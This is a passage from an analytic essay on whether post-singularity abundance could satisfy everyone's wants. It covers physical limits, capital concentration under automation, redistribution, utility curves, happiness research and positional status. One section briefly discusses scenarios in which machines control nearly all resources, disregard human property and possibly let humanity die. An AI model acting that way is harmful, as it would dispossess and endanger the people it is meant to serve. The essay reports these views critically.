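They argue more generally that long-run growth in output must fall below any constant percentage rate, however small. A civilisation expanding at the speed of light for a time t gains matter in proportion to t³, so doubling the time multiplies the matter by eight. Compound growth doubles at fixed intervals, so it eventually overtakes any cubic growth.

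Sandberg and Manheim argue that value could not grow without limit even if people kept finding better ways to arrange the same matter, because a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many possible arrangements. Anyone who ranks them places the best a finite number of steps above the worst. If a person assigns numbers to the arrangements, those numbers must also be finite, because a person is a physical being with limited room to store them. No choice that people could make would then have infinite value.

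One objection to this is that some goods are infinitely better than others, so that no quantity of bananas could make up for losing one's life. In a finite world, finite numbers can represent such a ranking, even though it seems to need infinite ones. Suppose the world can hold at most nine units each of goods A, B and C, and any amount of A beats any amount of B, which beats any amount of C. Weights of 100 for A, 10 for B and 1 for C preserve this ranking, since one unit of A scores 100, while nine units of B and nine of C together score 99. For a maximum of M units of each, the weights are (M + 1)², M + 1 and 1. Sandberg and Manheim give the highest weight as M² + 1, which is slightly too small (82 in this example), but correcting it doesn't change their conclusion.

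The argument assumes that the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics are absolute, that brains obey physics, and that value depends only on physical states and on what physical brains can conceive of. Sandberg and Manheim concede that any of this physics could be wrong, as many earlier theories were, but they answer that new theories have tended to tighten limits. Relativity, for example, excluded motions that Newton's mechanics had allowed. This pattern makes a way around the limits less likely but doesn't rule it out, and someone with an unbounded utility function might care a lot about even a tiny chance of infinite resources.

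If they are right, even the altruist's preferences have a best attainable outcome, but reaching it would take the entire reachable universe.

### Why a large total may not reach everyone

The second half of premise 2 is about who receives these resources. Today most people live mainly on wages. A person's yearly income can be written as

income = wL + rK + T,

where w is the wage, L the hours worked, r the return on capital, K the capital the person owns, and T any transfers from the state or from charity. Capital here means everything productive apart from labour. If machines do every job better than people, and for less than it costs to feed a person, w falls towards zero. Someone with no capital then depends entirely on T, however rich the world as a whole may be. The worry is two centuries old. Krugman recounts that the economist David Ricardo changed his mind in 1821 and conceded that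 machinery was often "very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

In *If the stars were given out today*, the blogger lovre calculates how many stars people would receive if they were distributed in proportion to present wealth. With 2 × 10²¹ stars and 450 trillion dollars of world wealth, each dollar of wealth would bring 4.4 million stars. People with less than 10,000 dollars make up two-fifths of the population and own 0.5 per cent of the wealth, but they would still average about 3 billion stars each. Those with more than a million dollars would average almost 8 trillion. If only the Milky Way were available, the averages would be a sixth of a star and 400 stars, and even a sixth of a star gives off far more energy than humanity uses now. But these averages include people who would receive no stars because they have no wealth. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in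 the 22nd Century*, note that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth.

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, argue that full automation would concentrate ownership further. They build on Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates over the generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy taxes prevent it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. Extra tools add little without extra workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose.

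The elasticity of substitution, E, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. In a standard model, the ratio of capital's share of income to labour's share changes in proportion to (K/L)^((E − 1)/E), where K/L is capital per worker. Suppose that capital receives 30 per cent of income, and capital per worker then grows a hundredfold. If E is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 0.4 per cent. If E is 2, it rises to 81 per cent. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that most estimates put E well below 1, too low for accumulation to keep raising capital's share. Trammell and Patel accept those estimates for the past, but expect E to rise above 1 when machines can do everything that workers do. A singularity presupposes such machines, so past estimates are weak evidence about what would follow it.

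Trammell and Patel describe the result using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They think income inequality could settle at a level such as 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return on their investments. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality would keep rising if the rich went on saving more and finding better investments. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 22 per cent a year while the other grows by 20 per cent, the first will be about five times as large after a century and about 15 million times as large after a thousand years.

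The model in *Uneven Growth* (2022) produces a milder form of this effect even though all households earn the same return. In the long run, it gives

r − ρ = pσα.

Automation raises α, the share of income that goes to capital after depreciation, so fortunes that escape dissipation grow faster. The size of the effect depends on p, the yearly chance that a household's fortune dissipates, and σ, a measure of how much people prefer steady consumption. If p is 2 per cent and σ is 2, a rise in α from 0.3 to 0.9 widens the gap between the return on wealth, r, and the rate at which people discount the future, ρ, from 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points.

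### Whether small transfers would be enough

None of these models implies that anyone would be poor in absolute terms. Shulman points out that governments already redistribute a noticeable part of what their countries produce, and in some places half of it. If output rose a thousandfold and they kept redistributing the same share, people would on average be hundreds of times richer than now. Much smaller taxes would also be enough to prevent poverty. World output is roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, or 12,500 dollars per person. If it grew a thousandfold and governments shared out 1 per cent of it equally, everybody would receive 125,000 dollars a year. Supplying each of eight billion people with a million watts would take 8 × 10¹⁵ watts, about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's output.

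Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that a very small tax would be enough if somebody could enforce it. He would happily live in a world where other people own galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and didn't age. He says Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone had 10 million dollars a year. A million watts would be enough for the woman who wants a long life but not for the altruist. The disagreement is partly about fairness and partly about the more practical matter of power, since people who own galaxies might also control the governments that are supposed to tax them.

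Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because a society that no longer needs human effort won't have to reward it. But investors can move their capital to avoid taxes. If capital returns 100 per cent a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes will have twice as much there after one year. A tax haven could grow until it was too strong for other countries to punish, so a lasting tax would need worldwide agreement.

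Natural resources can't be moved to avoid tax in this way, and taxing them doesn't reduce the supply, since nobody manufactures land or stars. Trammell and Patel consider such a tax too small to contain inequality, because natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of income. But they add that this share would presumably approach 100 per cent near the limits of technology. A singularity in the sense used here ends at those limits, so their objection applies only to the years of transition. After that, it would matter who gets the first claim to places that nobody owns today. Shulman notes that most of the Earth's natural resources lie in international waters, and that if waste heat became the limit on industry, governments could distribute rights to emit it by population.

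Ownership might also become fixed early. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander summarises an essay from the blog No Set Gauge. It argues that once machines do all the work and give everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate, so those who are rich at the transition will stay rich and nobody else can catch up. Alexander doubts this. Fortunes can split among many children, and people who save early can pull ahead of those who don't. If investments returned a thousandfold in the first year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million. He also thinks it quite likely that voters who tolerate billionaires today would tax immortal ones.

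That last reason requires voters to keep some power. Trammell and Patel acknowledge the argument that democracy spread because industry needed workers and could fade when it no longer does. They answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which might stay widely distributed. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz cites, expects the human share of useful violence to fall to zero along with the human share of capital. Kulveit has the better case for the world after a singularity, since machines that outdo people at everything else would presumably outdo them at fighting too. Transfers would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the machines, unless institutions from before the transition still bound them.

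### If machines hold nearly everything

The economists' models assume that human property survives. Mowshowitz considers this the weakest part of the models, and quotes Yudkowsky comparing human property claims to a crayon note waved at the sea. If machines can own capital, the ones that invest best may end up with nearly all of it. Even if they can't, nothing guarantees that they will respect property claims that people can no longer enforce.

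Nesov thinks that people could live well even if machines kept almost the whole universe and left humanity a tiny share. Machines that no longer had any use for people would have no reason to exploit them the way farmers exploit animals. They would need only a slight regard for human welfare to keep humanity alive, because doing so would take so little of their resources, and training on human writing might give them that regard. One part in 10²⁰ of the reachable universe's starlight would equal the Sun's whole output. Nesov still considers this outcome a great loss, because a small share would limit how far people could develop and how long their civilisation could last.

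Readers of the essay objected to the assumption that the machines would care slightly about humanity. One called this a fragile balance, because machines that cared a little less would let humanity die out and machines that cared a little more would share power. Another borrowed a comparison from Yudkowsky. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of a four-billion-dollar fortune is two dollars, yet billionaires do not give two dollars to everyone who wants it. Nesov replied that a billionaire faces countless such requests and could not meet them all, whereas humanity is a single, conspicuous case. This fairly answers the comparison but leaves open whether the machines would care at all, and Nesov accepts that his argument fails if they don't.

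People may also not be safe in the short run, even if providing for them would take few resources in the long run. Machines built to expand quickly might take the Earth apart first because it is convenient. Nesov concedes that machines sufficiently unwilling to spare resources could let everyone alive die and later rebuild humanity from genetic data and the records of the internet. He counts this as preserving the future of humanity, but it would not satisfy premise 2, because the woman who wanted a long life would be dead and the shares would go to people who do not exist yet.

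## Whether a person's wants run out

Even if everyone receives an equal share of the stars, the argument from abundance also needs premise 3, that this finite share would bring its owner close to full satisfaction. It seems most likely to come close to satisfying the wants people have for themselves, such as comfort, health, travel and a long life.

### Preferring more and having enough

Economists usually assume that people always prefer more to less. This assumption, called non-satiation, explains why shoppers in their models spend their whole budget. Economists often go further and present it as a fact about human nature that people have unlimited wants and limited resources for satisfying them, according to *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022).

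In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes expected people's wants to run out in part. He thought the desire to be superior to others might have no limit, but that people could satisfy their "absolute" needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have. Supposing that people would be eight times better off in a hundred years, he concluded that humanity might by then have solved its economic problem, or be close to doing so, if there were no major wars and little population growth.

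Keynes counted absolute needs as satisfied once we "prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes". This is a test of what people will work for, so someone can pass it and still want more. A man who stops work at noon to go fishing passes it, although he might gladly accept a second house as a gift. After a singularity, machines would do the building, so he could have both the house and the fishing.

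Living standards in Britain and the United States have since risen by about as much as Keynes predicted, but full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he imagined. Some of them may be working for status or because they enjoy it, which would not contradict him. Others may be working to buy things that did not exist in 1930, which would suggest that absolute needs grow as technology improves.

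Someone can always want more (non-satiation) and still be almost completely satisfied. If her utility from a share x of resources is x/(x + k), with k positive, she prefers a larger share even when her utility is close to its maximum. Premise 3 therefore depends on how quickly the value of extra resources falls.

### Three curves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls values resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy them almost completely, and insatiable if more resources would always get their holder substantially more of what they value. For example, three people might have different utility functions, where x is the amount of resources each person has. A woman who wants a long and healthy life has satiable preferences, u = x/(x + k), where k is a positive constant. A traveller has logarithmic preferences, u = ln x, so every doubling of his resources is worth the same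 to him. A collector who wants to own stars and values each one as much as the last has linear preferences, u = x.

The table compares them for shares of different sizes, measured by power. It assumes that a million watts would half satisfy the woman and that 8.2 billion people divide the total.

| Share | Woman: utility out of 100% | Traveller: doublings above a million watts | Collector: fraction of the value of owning everything |
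|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million watts | 50% | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ |
| 99 million watts | 99% | 6.6 | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Equal share of the Sun's output | 99.999999998% | 35.5 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Equal share of the reachable universe's starlight | Almost exactly 100% | 102 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| All of that starlight | Almost exactly 100% | 135 | 1 |

The woman would be easy to satisfy even if her needs were far greater than this. Someone with a rare illness might need a thousand times as much as other people to live equally well, which would make k a thousand times larger. An equal share of the Sun's output would still bring that person within one part in 50 million of full satisfaction. Even if k were 20 times the energy that all of humanity uses today, the share would provide more than 99 per cent of full satisfaction.

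The traveller's utility has no maximum. Since ln(2x) = ln x + ln 2, every doubling adds about 0.69, so going from one galaxy to two adds as much as going from one million watts to two million. There are 135 doublings between a million watts and all the starlight in the reachable universe, and an equal share gives him 102 of them, or about 76 per cent. To get 99 per cent of the way he would need 39 per cent of the starlight, so at most two people like him could be that satisfied at once. Under a threshold definition that counts him as satisfied with a thousand times what the richest person has today, billions of people like him could be satisfied at once.

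The collector gets about one ten-billionth of what owning everything would give her. As with the altruist, a larger universe would not increase that fraction.

### When only some wants are satiable

Most people have several kinds of want at once. A person might care mostly about comfort and very slightly about owning stars, with a utility of

u = ln x + εx,

where ε is a small positive number. An extra unit of resources adds roughly 1/x through the first term and ε through the second. While x is small, 1/x is much larger than ε, and the linear part hardly matters. The two are equal at x = 1/ε, and beyond that point the linear part contributes more of each gain.

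The change is sharper if the person has to divide her resources between comfort, c, and a collection of stars, g. Her utility is ln c + εg, where c + g is her whole share. She spends everything on comfort until c reaches 1/ε, and everything beyond that on the collection. Suppose one unit is a million watts and ε is a billionth. With a single unit, she cares a billion times more about extra comfort than about extra stars, and nobody watching her would guess that she wanted any stars. With an equal share of the Sun's output, about 50 billion units, she would spend 2 per cent on comfort and the rest on the collection. With an equal share of the reachable universe, she would spend practically everything on the collection.

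A want can take over a person's spending even if its returns diminish, as long as they diminish more slowly than the returns to his other wants. Suppose someone's utility is a/(a + 1) + 0.01 ln b, where a is spending on comfort and b is spending on travel. He devotes about 5 per cent of his spending to travel when he has three units to spend, and 99 per cent when he has a million. He wants comfort as much as ever, but spending more on it now adds very little.

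In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, William MacAskill similarly expects that many groups could come to value resources linearly after superintelligence, because they will already have satisfied their preferences that have diminishing returns. He adds that their remaining wants need not be generous, since people might collect galaxies the way others collect stamps.

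It is unclear how many people have a linear want of this kind. A person with the utility function ln x + εx and an equal share of the reachable universe would accept a gamble with a 51 per cent chance of doubling her share and a 49 per cent chance of dropping to a million watts. Most people would presumably refuse to risk a galaxy-sized estate for a second one they would hardly ever visit. If they would refuse at any size, their desire to collect is not linear, however strong it is. But their answers may be unreliable, because nobody has an intuitive sense of such large amounts.

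A longer life is a more plausible example of a linear want. The woman is easy to satisfy if she wants three hundred healthy years. But if she values each additional year as much as the one before, she becomes like the collector, because a body that runs on 100 watts uses the same energy every year. She would want to live until the usable energy ran out, and another person's share would always give her more years.

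*Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?* discusses an extreme case, the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature whose gains from consuming resources never diminish. One reader of the essay suspected that our intuitions about the monster are really about impostors who claim to be insatiable to get more. This suspicion is reasonable, because people have a reason to claim boundless need whenever doing so brings them a larger share, and that makes their statements poor evidence of what they want.

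### How much money people say they want

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose the prize they would want from a hypothetical lottery. The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time. The chance of winning was the same for every prize, so participants could ask for more without accepting worse odds or harder work.

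If everyone had unlimited wants, everyone should have chosen 100 billion dollars. Between 8 and 39 per cent did, depending on the country. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose 10 million dollars or less, and Bain reports that most people in India and Russia chose a million or less. Those who chose the maximum tended to be younger and to live in cities, and they valued power, success and independence more. Gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference.

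These amounts are modest by the standards of a singularity. Ten million dollars each for 8.2 billion people would total 82 quadrillion dollars, about 180 times the world's current wealth. The Sun gives off tens of trillions of times as much energy as people use now.

But a hypothetical lottery has weaknesses as a measure of wants. A winner of 100 billion dollars could keep 10 million and give away the rest, so people who turned down the larger prize must have expected it to bring trouble or no benefit, or else wanted to appear modest. They were also thinking of what money buys today, which doesn't include a thousand years of health. If it did, some of them might ask for more.

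The study may also overstate how many people are insatiable. A woman who needed 20 billion dollars for her ideal life would have to choose 100 billion, because the next prize down was 10 billion. People who chose the maximum were also more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people, although they didn't rank helping others higher among their values. Some of them may have wanted a limited amount for themselves and more for others.

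Economists objected that the study had overlooked evidence of insatiable wants. According to *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, from CUSP, a research centre that studies sustainable prosperity, they cited papers by the economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who had used American surveys from 1975 to 1991. On this view, a new want always replaces a satisfied one, so people never run out of wants even as they grow richer. In the first curve, this means k rises with x. If k is always a ninth of x, a person's share, then x/(x + k) stays at 90 per cent however large the share becomes.

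*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) went back to the same surveys and argued that the earlier papers had used highly selective parts of them. In the full data, which covered 11,865 people, about a third reported no unfulfilled economic wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer such wants on average. This is good evidence against the claim that new wants always replace old ones, but weaker evidence that wants run out for everyone, since the other two-thirds still had some.

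### Income and life satisfaction

Researchers have also measured whether richer people are more satisfied with their lives. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day feelings stopped improving with income above about 75,000 dollars a year, although people with higher incomes still rated their lives more highly overall.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt, collecting about 1.7 million answers, and also asked how satisfied they were with their lives overall. Both measures rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same improvement. For momentary feelings, the slope was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above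 it.

Killingsworth thinks the earlier plateau may have come from the 2010 study's yes-or-no questions. More than 80 per cent of answers from people with higher incomes were already the best possible, so there was little room to show further improvement. His own scale was continuous, and only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top.

In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and the psychologist Barbara Mellers proposed a compromise in which happiness rises with the logarithm of income on average, but levels off above 100,000 dollars among the unhappiest fifth of people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that they had taken this threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, he found no strong evidence of levelling off, though the data were sparse above 200,000 dollars.

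Other countries may differ. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) analyzed surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States, using algorithms that do not assume in advance how life satisfaction changes with income. It found strong evidence that life satisfaction stops rising with household income above about 50,000 euros in Germany and 40,000 pounds in Britain, but found no such limit in the United States.

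*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared 33,269 Americans with two groups of wealthy people, one of 49 and the other of 2,129. The wealthy were clearly more satisfied than people earning over 500,000 dollars a year. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was just above 4 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?*

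Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues (2018) appear to have already studied the larger wealthy group in *The Amount and Source of Millionaires’ Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness*. Within that group, wealth made little difference to average satisfaction, which ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale between people with as little as 1.5 million dollars and people with more than 15 million. This could mean that wants run out, or that the scale is too coarse to register improvements near the top.

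In a second survey, Donnelly and colleagues asked millionaires how much more wealth would make them perfectly happy. They asked only those who had rated their happiness at 8 out of 10 or lower and thought more money could help. At every level of wealth, the most common answer was ten times as much, followed by five times and then double. If they had all wanted the same fixed sum, the richer ones should have asked for smaller multiples. Their answers fit the traveller's logarithmic curve better than the woman's satiable one, although people often mispredict what will make them happy.

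These income studies are all correlational, so the link may exist because happier people earn more. Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance picks the winners. econlife's *Winning the Lottery* (2023) describes a study of 3,362 Swedish winners, which found that five to 22 years later they had not squandered the money or become less happy. This makes it less likely that wealth is useless or harmful, but it doesn't show at what level of wealth the benefits end.

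None of this evidence can show whether utility would level off or keep rising logarithmically at the wealth a singularity might bring. One satiable utility curve is x/(x + k), where x is annual income and k is 100,000 dollars. Incomes of 25,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 400,000 dollars give utilities of 0.20, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.80. Each doubling adds between 0.13 and 0.17, so the curve would look almost logarithmic in a noisy survey. The difference becomes clear only at much higher incomes, where the next two doublings add 0.09 and 0.05. In *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (Nautilus, 2023), Killingsworth said he had good data up to about 500,000 dollars a year, fewer than five doublings above 20,000 dollars. An equal share of the Sun's energy output is more than 40 doublings above what the average person uses today.

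Satisfaction surveys also don't measure whether people's preferences are satisfied. The neighbour could rate his life 7 out of 7 because nobody has told him about the bulldozers in his valley. A rich person's high score may partly reflect being richer than others, and that benefit would disappear if everyone's wealth grew equally. Bain and Bongiorno's lottery is closer to what premise 3 requires because it is about what people want, but even its top prize is limited to what one person could own in today's economy.

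### Whether selfish wants saturate

There is no direct evidence on whether selfish wants would run out, and people who think about the far future disagree. The computer scientist Wei Dai expects people to satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once everyone is much richer. He thinks they would then use most of their resources to serve moral values that can absorb any amount. He asked what selfish consumption could look like a million years from now, but conceded that he might be failing to imagine it.

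Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, replied that it is very unclear whether selfish wants can be satiated. People today spend the vast majority of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. They are much richer than their ancestors, but Barnett sees no obvious sign that they are more altruistic, at least judging by the share of income they give to charity. He acknowledged that the debate is complicated and far from settled. MacAskill adds that billionaires give away only a slightly larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does.

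People would give away a constant share of their income if their selfish and charitable wants were both logarithmic. Suppose a person's utility is ln c + w ln g, where c is her spending on herself, g is her giving, and w is the weight she puts on giving. She then gives away w/(1 + w) of her income. If w is 0.02, she gives about 2 per cent, whether she earns 50,000 dollars or 50 billion.

If selfish wants were satiable and charitable ones logarithmic, people should give a larger share of their income to charity as they get richer. In the example of comfort and travel, if b is spending on charity, a tenfold increase in resources, from three units to 30, would raise the charitable share from 5 to about 20 per cent. If no such rise has happened, selfish wants have probably not come close to running out at the incomes people have reached so far. But private giving may be a poor measure of altruism,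 because governments now provide much of what charities once did, and voters who support the taxes that fund this may be satisfying their altruism that way.

Barnett's evidence therefore counts against the idea that selfish wants are already nearly exhausted, but Dai's prediction is about people who are millions of times richer. The person who cares slightly about owning stars would spend nothing on them until she had a billion units of a million watts each, and nobody has ever come close to having that much. A weak moral want could likewise have no effect on what people spend until they were that rich.

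Dai's argument is strongest if people remain roughly as they are. Someone with one body and 24 hours in a day can eat only so many meals and visit only so many places, and a million watts would power 10,000 human-sized robots to help her. But technology could also change how much one person can enjoy. If she could enlarge her mind, a brain that now runs on 20 watts might find good uses for 20 million, and then for 20 trillion. Her k would grow with her share, so owning a galaxy might leave her no closer to satisfied than owning a house once did.

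## Wants that conflict however much there is

Keynes thought the desire to be superior to others might have no limit. That desire is a problem for premise 4 of the argument from abundance, that no one's satisfaction requires another person's frustration. The two rival pianists, for example, can't both be the most admired. Being the most admired is a positional good, one whose value to its holder depends on how it ranks against what others have.

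### Goetz's argument about status

The writer Phil Goetz described what positional wants would mean for a machine that tries to give people what they value. He began with the memoirs of the actor George Hamilton and the film producer Robert Evans, because it is easier to see what people want when they can afford anything. Some people in these books enjoyed possessions for their own sake, like a man who spends years alone with his antique cars. Others wanted to own the longest yacht, whatever its length. Goetz first described this as a difference between men and women, but he had done no survey and said that the sexes were not his point.

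He distinguished non-positional value, which depends on a thing's own properties, from positional value, which depends on the thing's rank among others of its kind. Everyone can have a comfortable, fast yacht, but only one person can have the longest.

Goetz then imagines two machines. One serves people with non-positional values. It has the difficult job of working out what each person would like, but it could succeed. The other serves people who want to be considered better than everyone else. It can raise one person only by lowering someone else, so it must fail however clever it is. Goetz mentions some bizarre ways around this, such as sending people on journeys near the speed of light so that each person's time at the top would feel longer than their time at the bottom. He also notes that a machine maximising average satisfaction might painlessly kill everyone except one man and one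 woman, each of whom would then be the best of their sex.

Goetz argues that some people value status for itself, not just for what it can bring, because they keep seeking more of it even when they could exchange it for something else. He also rules out changing this desire or giving everybody the feeling of being on top, since a machine built to serve people's goals shouldn't start by correcting those goals.

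### Why average rank never rises

A short proof supports Goetz in the simplest case. Suppose N people stand in a single ranking without ties, and each person's utility is the share of the other people who rank below them. The person in place r has N − r people below, and therefore a utility of

U = (N − r)/(N − 1).

In every pair of people, exactly one ranks above the other. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if we count the people below each person and add up the counts, we always get N(N − 1)/2. Dividing by N − 1 gives a total utility of N/2, or an average of one half per person. Four pianists, for example, have utilities of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

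The amount of resources does not appear in this calculation, so the average is the same in a poor village as in a civilisation that spans galaxies. Changing people's ranks only changes who gets which number. Among eight billion people, only about 80 million can have a utility of 0.99 or more. Equality doesn't raise the average either, because if a tie counts as half a win for both people, everyone in an equal world gets exactly one half.

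Utility may not rise evenly with rank. If a person's utility is the square root of the share of people ranked below them, so that moving up matters more near the bottom than near the top, the average for a large population is about two-thirds. If people only want to avoid the lowest tenth, nine-tenths of them can be fully satisfied. But someone must still be last, and each place in the ranking still has a fixed utility.

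Many philosophers and economists call positional competition zero-sum, meaning that the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, argues that this is hardly ever true of positional competition as philosophers now understand it. The economist Fred Hirsch, who introduced the term "positional good" in 1976, meant goods in fixed supply that people can get only by being richer than others. Competition for these goods is zero-sum, since one more beachfront house for one person is one fewer for someone else. Philosophers later applied the term to goods whose value to their owner depends on comparison with others, and gains and losses in value need not balance. If Ana and Ben both want to lead their political party, but it is Ana's lifelong dream and Ben is only mildly interested, Ana gains more by winning than Ben loses. Drissen proposes calling such contests "win-lose"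 instead.

This criticism limits what the rank proof can show, because the proof assumes a given rank is worth the same to everyone. If some people care more than others, a machine could raise the average above one half by giving the highest ranks to those who care most. Premise 4 still fails, because a win-lose contest always has a loser, but a loser who hardly cares may be almost fully satisfied.

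### Whether everyone can excel at something

The most common reply to the rank proof is that people do not have to compete in a single ranking. *Priority and position* (Freiman 2013) develops this reply from ideas of Robert Nozick and John Rawls. Philosophers compare publications, lawyers compare cases won, and neither group pays much attention to the other's achievements. Nozick suggested that everyone could be near the top by their own reckoning if each person gave most weight to what they did well. Freiman cites evidence that people do tend to value what they are good at. He adds that wealth creates more groups to excel in, because richer people can spend more time and money on chess tournaments, amateur film festivals and Civil War re-enactments. A singularity would presumably create many more such groups.

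More rankings raise average utility only if people weight them differently. Suppose everyone gives half the weight to wealth, a third to looks and a sixth to chess. The average utility from each ranking is one half, so the weighted average is also one half. It would still be one half with a thousand more rankings if everyone weighted them alike. But if one of two people is the better pianist and cares only about the piano, and the other is the better chess player and cares only about chess, both have a utility of 1.

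David Manheim, who wrote with Sandberg about the upper limit of value, defended the idea of separate rankings in a discussion of what people want once their basic needs are met. He contrasted being 1,352,235,363rd in the world by wealth and power with being the best left-handed pitcher in baseball's minor leagues. A reader replied that many small zero-sum games still add up to zero. If every left-handed pitcher wants to be the best, the rank proof applies to them as it does to humanity. The exception is a ranking that matters more to its winner than to the people below, such as a statistic that only one pitcher cares about.

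Another participant said separate rankings would work on two conditions. Members must care as much about their standing within a group as they would about their standing in the wider world if the group did not exist, and there must be no limit on the number of groups. Abundance would help meet the second condition but might not change what people care about. In a related discussion, a sceptic doubted that the champion of an online game is fully content to be first only there. The sceptic argued that people are built to care about status, and that if they could stop caring about one part of the ranking, it is unclear why they couldn't stop caring about all of it.

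How far the reply succeeds depends on how much weight people give to a general ranking that matters to everyone, such as fame. Let that weight be g, and suppose that abundance and separate rankings fully satisfy all of a person's other wants. The person's utility is then

U = (1 − g) + g × (share of people below them in the general ranking).

The lowest-ranked person has a utility of 1 − g, so everyone can be 99 per cent satisfied only if g is at most 0.01. One reader thought status matters much less than Goetz feared, because a middle-class person today probably lives far better than a king did in 4000 BC. Another participant guessed, with little confidence, that 75 per cent of people would rather be the king, giving a 50 per cent confidence interval from 25 to 95 per cent.

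*Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 6,642 mid-career Finns where their incomes ranked and let some of them choose one ranking in which to learn their true place. Of these, 45.1 per cent chose their occupation and only 5.4 per cent the whole country, which fits Freiman's view that people mostly make local comparisons. But people did not usually choose the ranking in which they expected to do best. Those who chose occupation, education or age expected on average to do worse there than in the median of their five rankings. This is evidence against Nozick's reply, which requires people to care most about the rankings in which they do well. The evidence is only indirect, because many participants seemed to want information they could use when negotiating pay or looking for a job, and people can want that information without valuing a high rank.

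Separate rankings are also less helpful to someone who wants admiration as well as rank. Suppose all eight billion people want to perform for two hours a day, and each also spends two hours a day listening to someone else. The average audience is then one person, and a pianist who draws 10,000 listeners leaves fewer for everyone else. Machines could supply simulated admirers, but the pianist might want human ones.

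### How much people care about rank

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between being ahead of others and having more in absolute terms. In one question, they could earn 50,000 dollars a year while others earned 25,000, or earn 100,000 while others earned 200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds. According to Harvard Magazine, 48 per cent preferred the world in which they earned less but were ahead of others.

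People care about rank more in some areas of life than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects results from such surveys, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods in the 1998 study and vacation time as the least positional. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional. This is encouraging for the woman who wants a long and healthy life, because her neighbours' good health is unlikely to make her less satisfied with her own.

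Asking people to choose between two worlds shows whether they care more about absolute or relative income, but not how much more. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, a 2005 study by Francisco Alpizar and colleagues, found that most people care about both. People cared about their relative position even for vacations and insurance, and about the absolute level even for cars and houses. Alpizar and colleagues attributed about 45 per cent of the benefit of a higher income to being richer compared with others.

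*Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, produced a smaller estimate. It gave 4,934 Americans imaginary choices that varied their own income, the average income in the country and what other people thought they earned. To discourage answers that merely sounded good, the researchers also paid participants for correctly predicting which option most others would choose. On average, the answers implied that people would give up 0.164 per cent of their income to make the average income 1 per cent lower, and 0.259 per cent to seem 1 per cent richer. If everyone's income rose by 1 per cent, comparison would therefore cancel about a sixth of what each person gained from their own rise.

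Some participants differed from the average and would have paid to make other people richer. Bottan and colleagues also estimated that privately knowing one is richer matters at most about a fifth as much as being seen to be richer. That weakens the case for separate rankings, because doing well in a ranking that no one else follows won't impress anyone.

The results also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Bottan and colleagues asked participants for their own choices, without payment for correct predictions, participants on average preferred to look poorer than they were. They may have been hiding their vanity, or the paid predictions may have exaggerated it, since people may think others are vainer than themselves. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* rejects the idea that people would give up real income for rank, and argues from new surveys and people's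 actual choices that they care about real income. Migration fits this view, because many people leave a country where they rank fairly high for a richer one where they start near the bottom.

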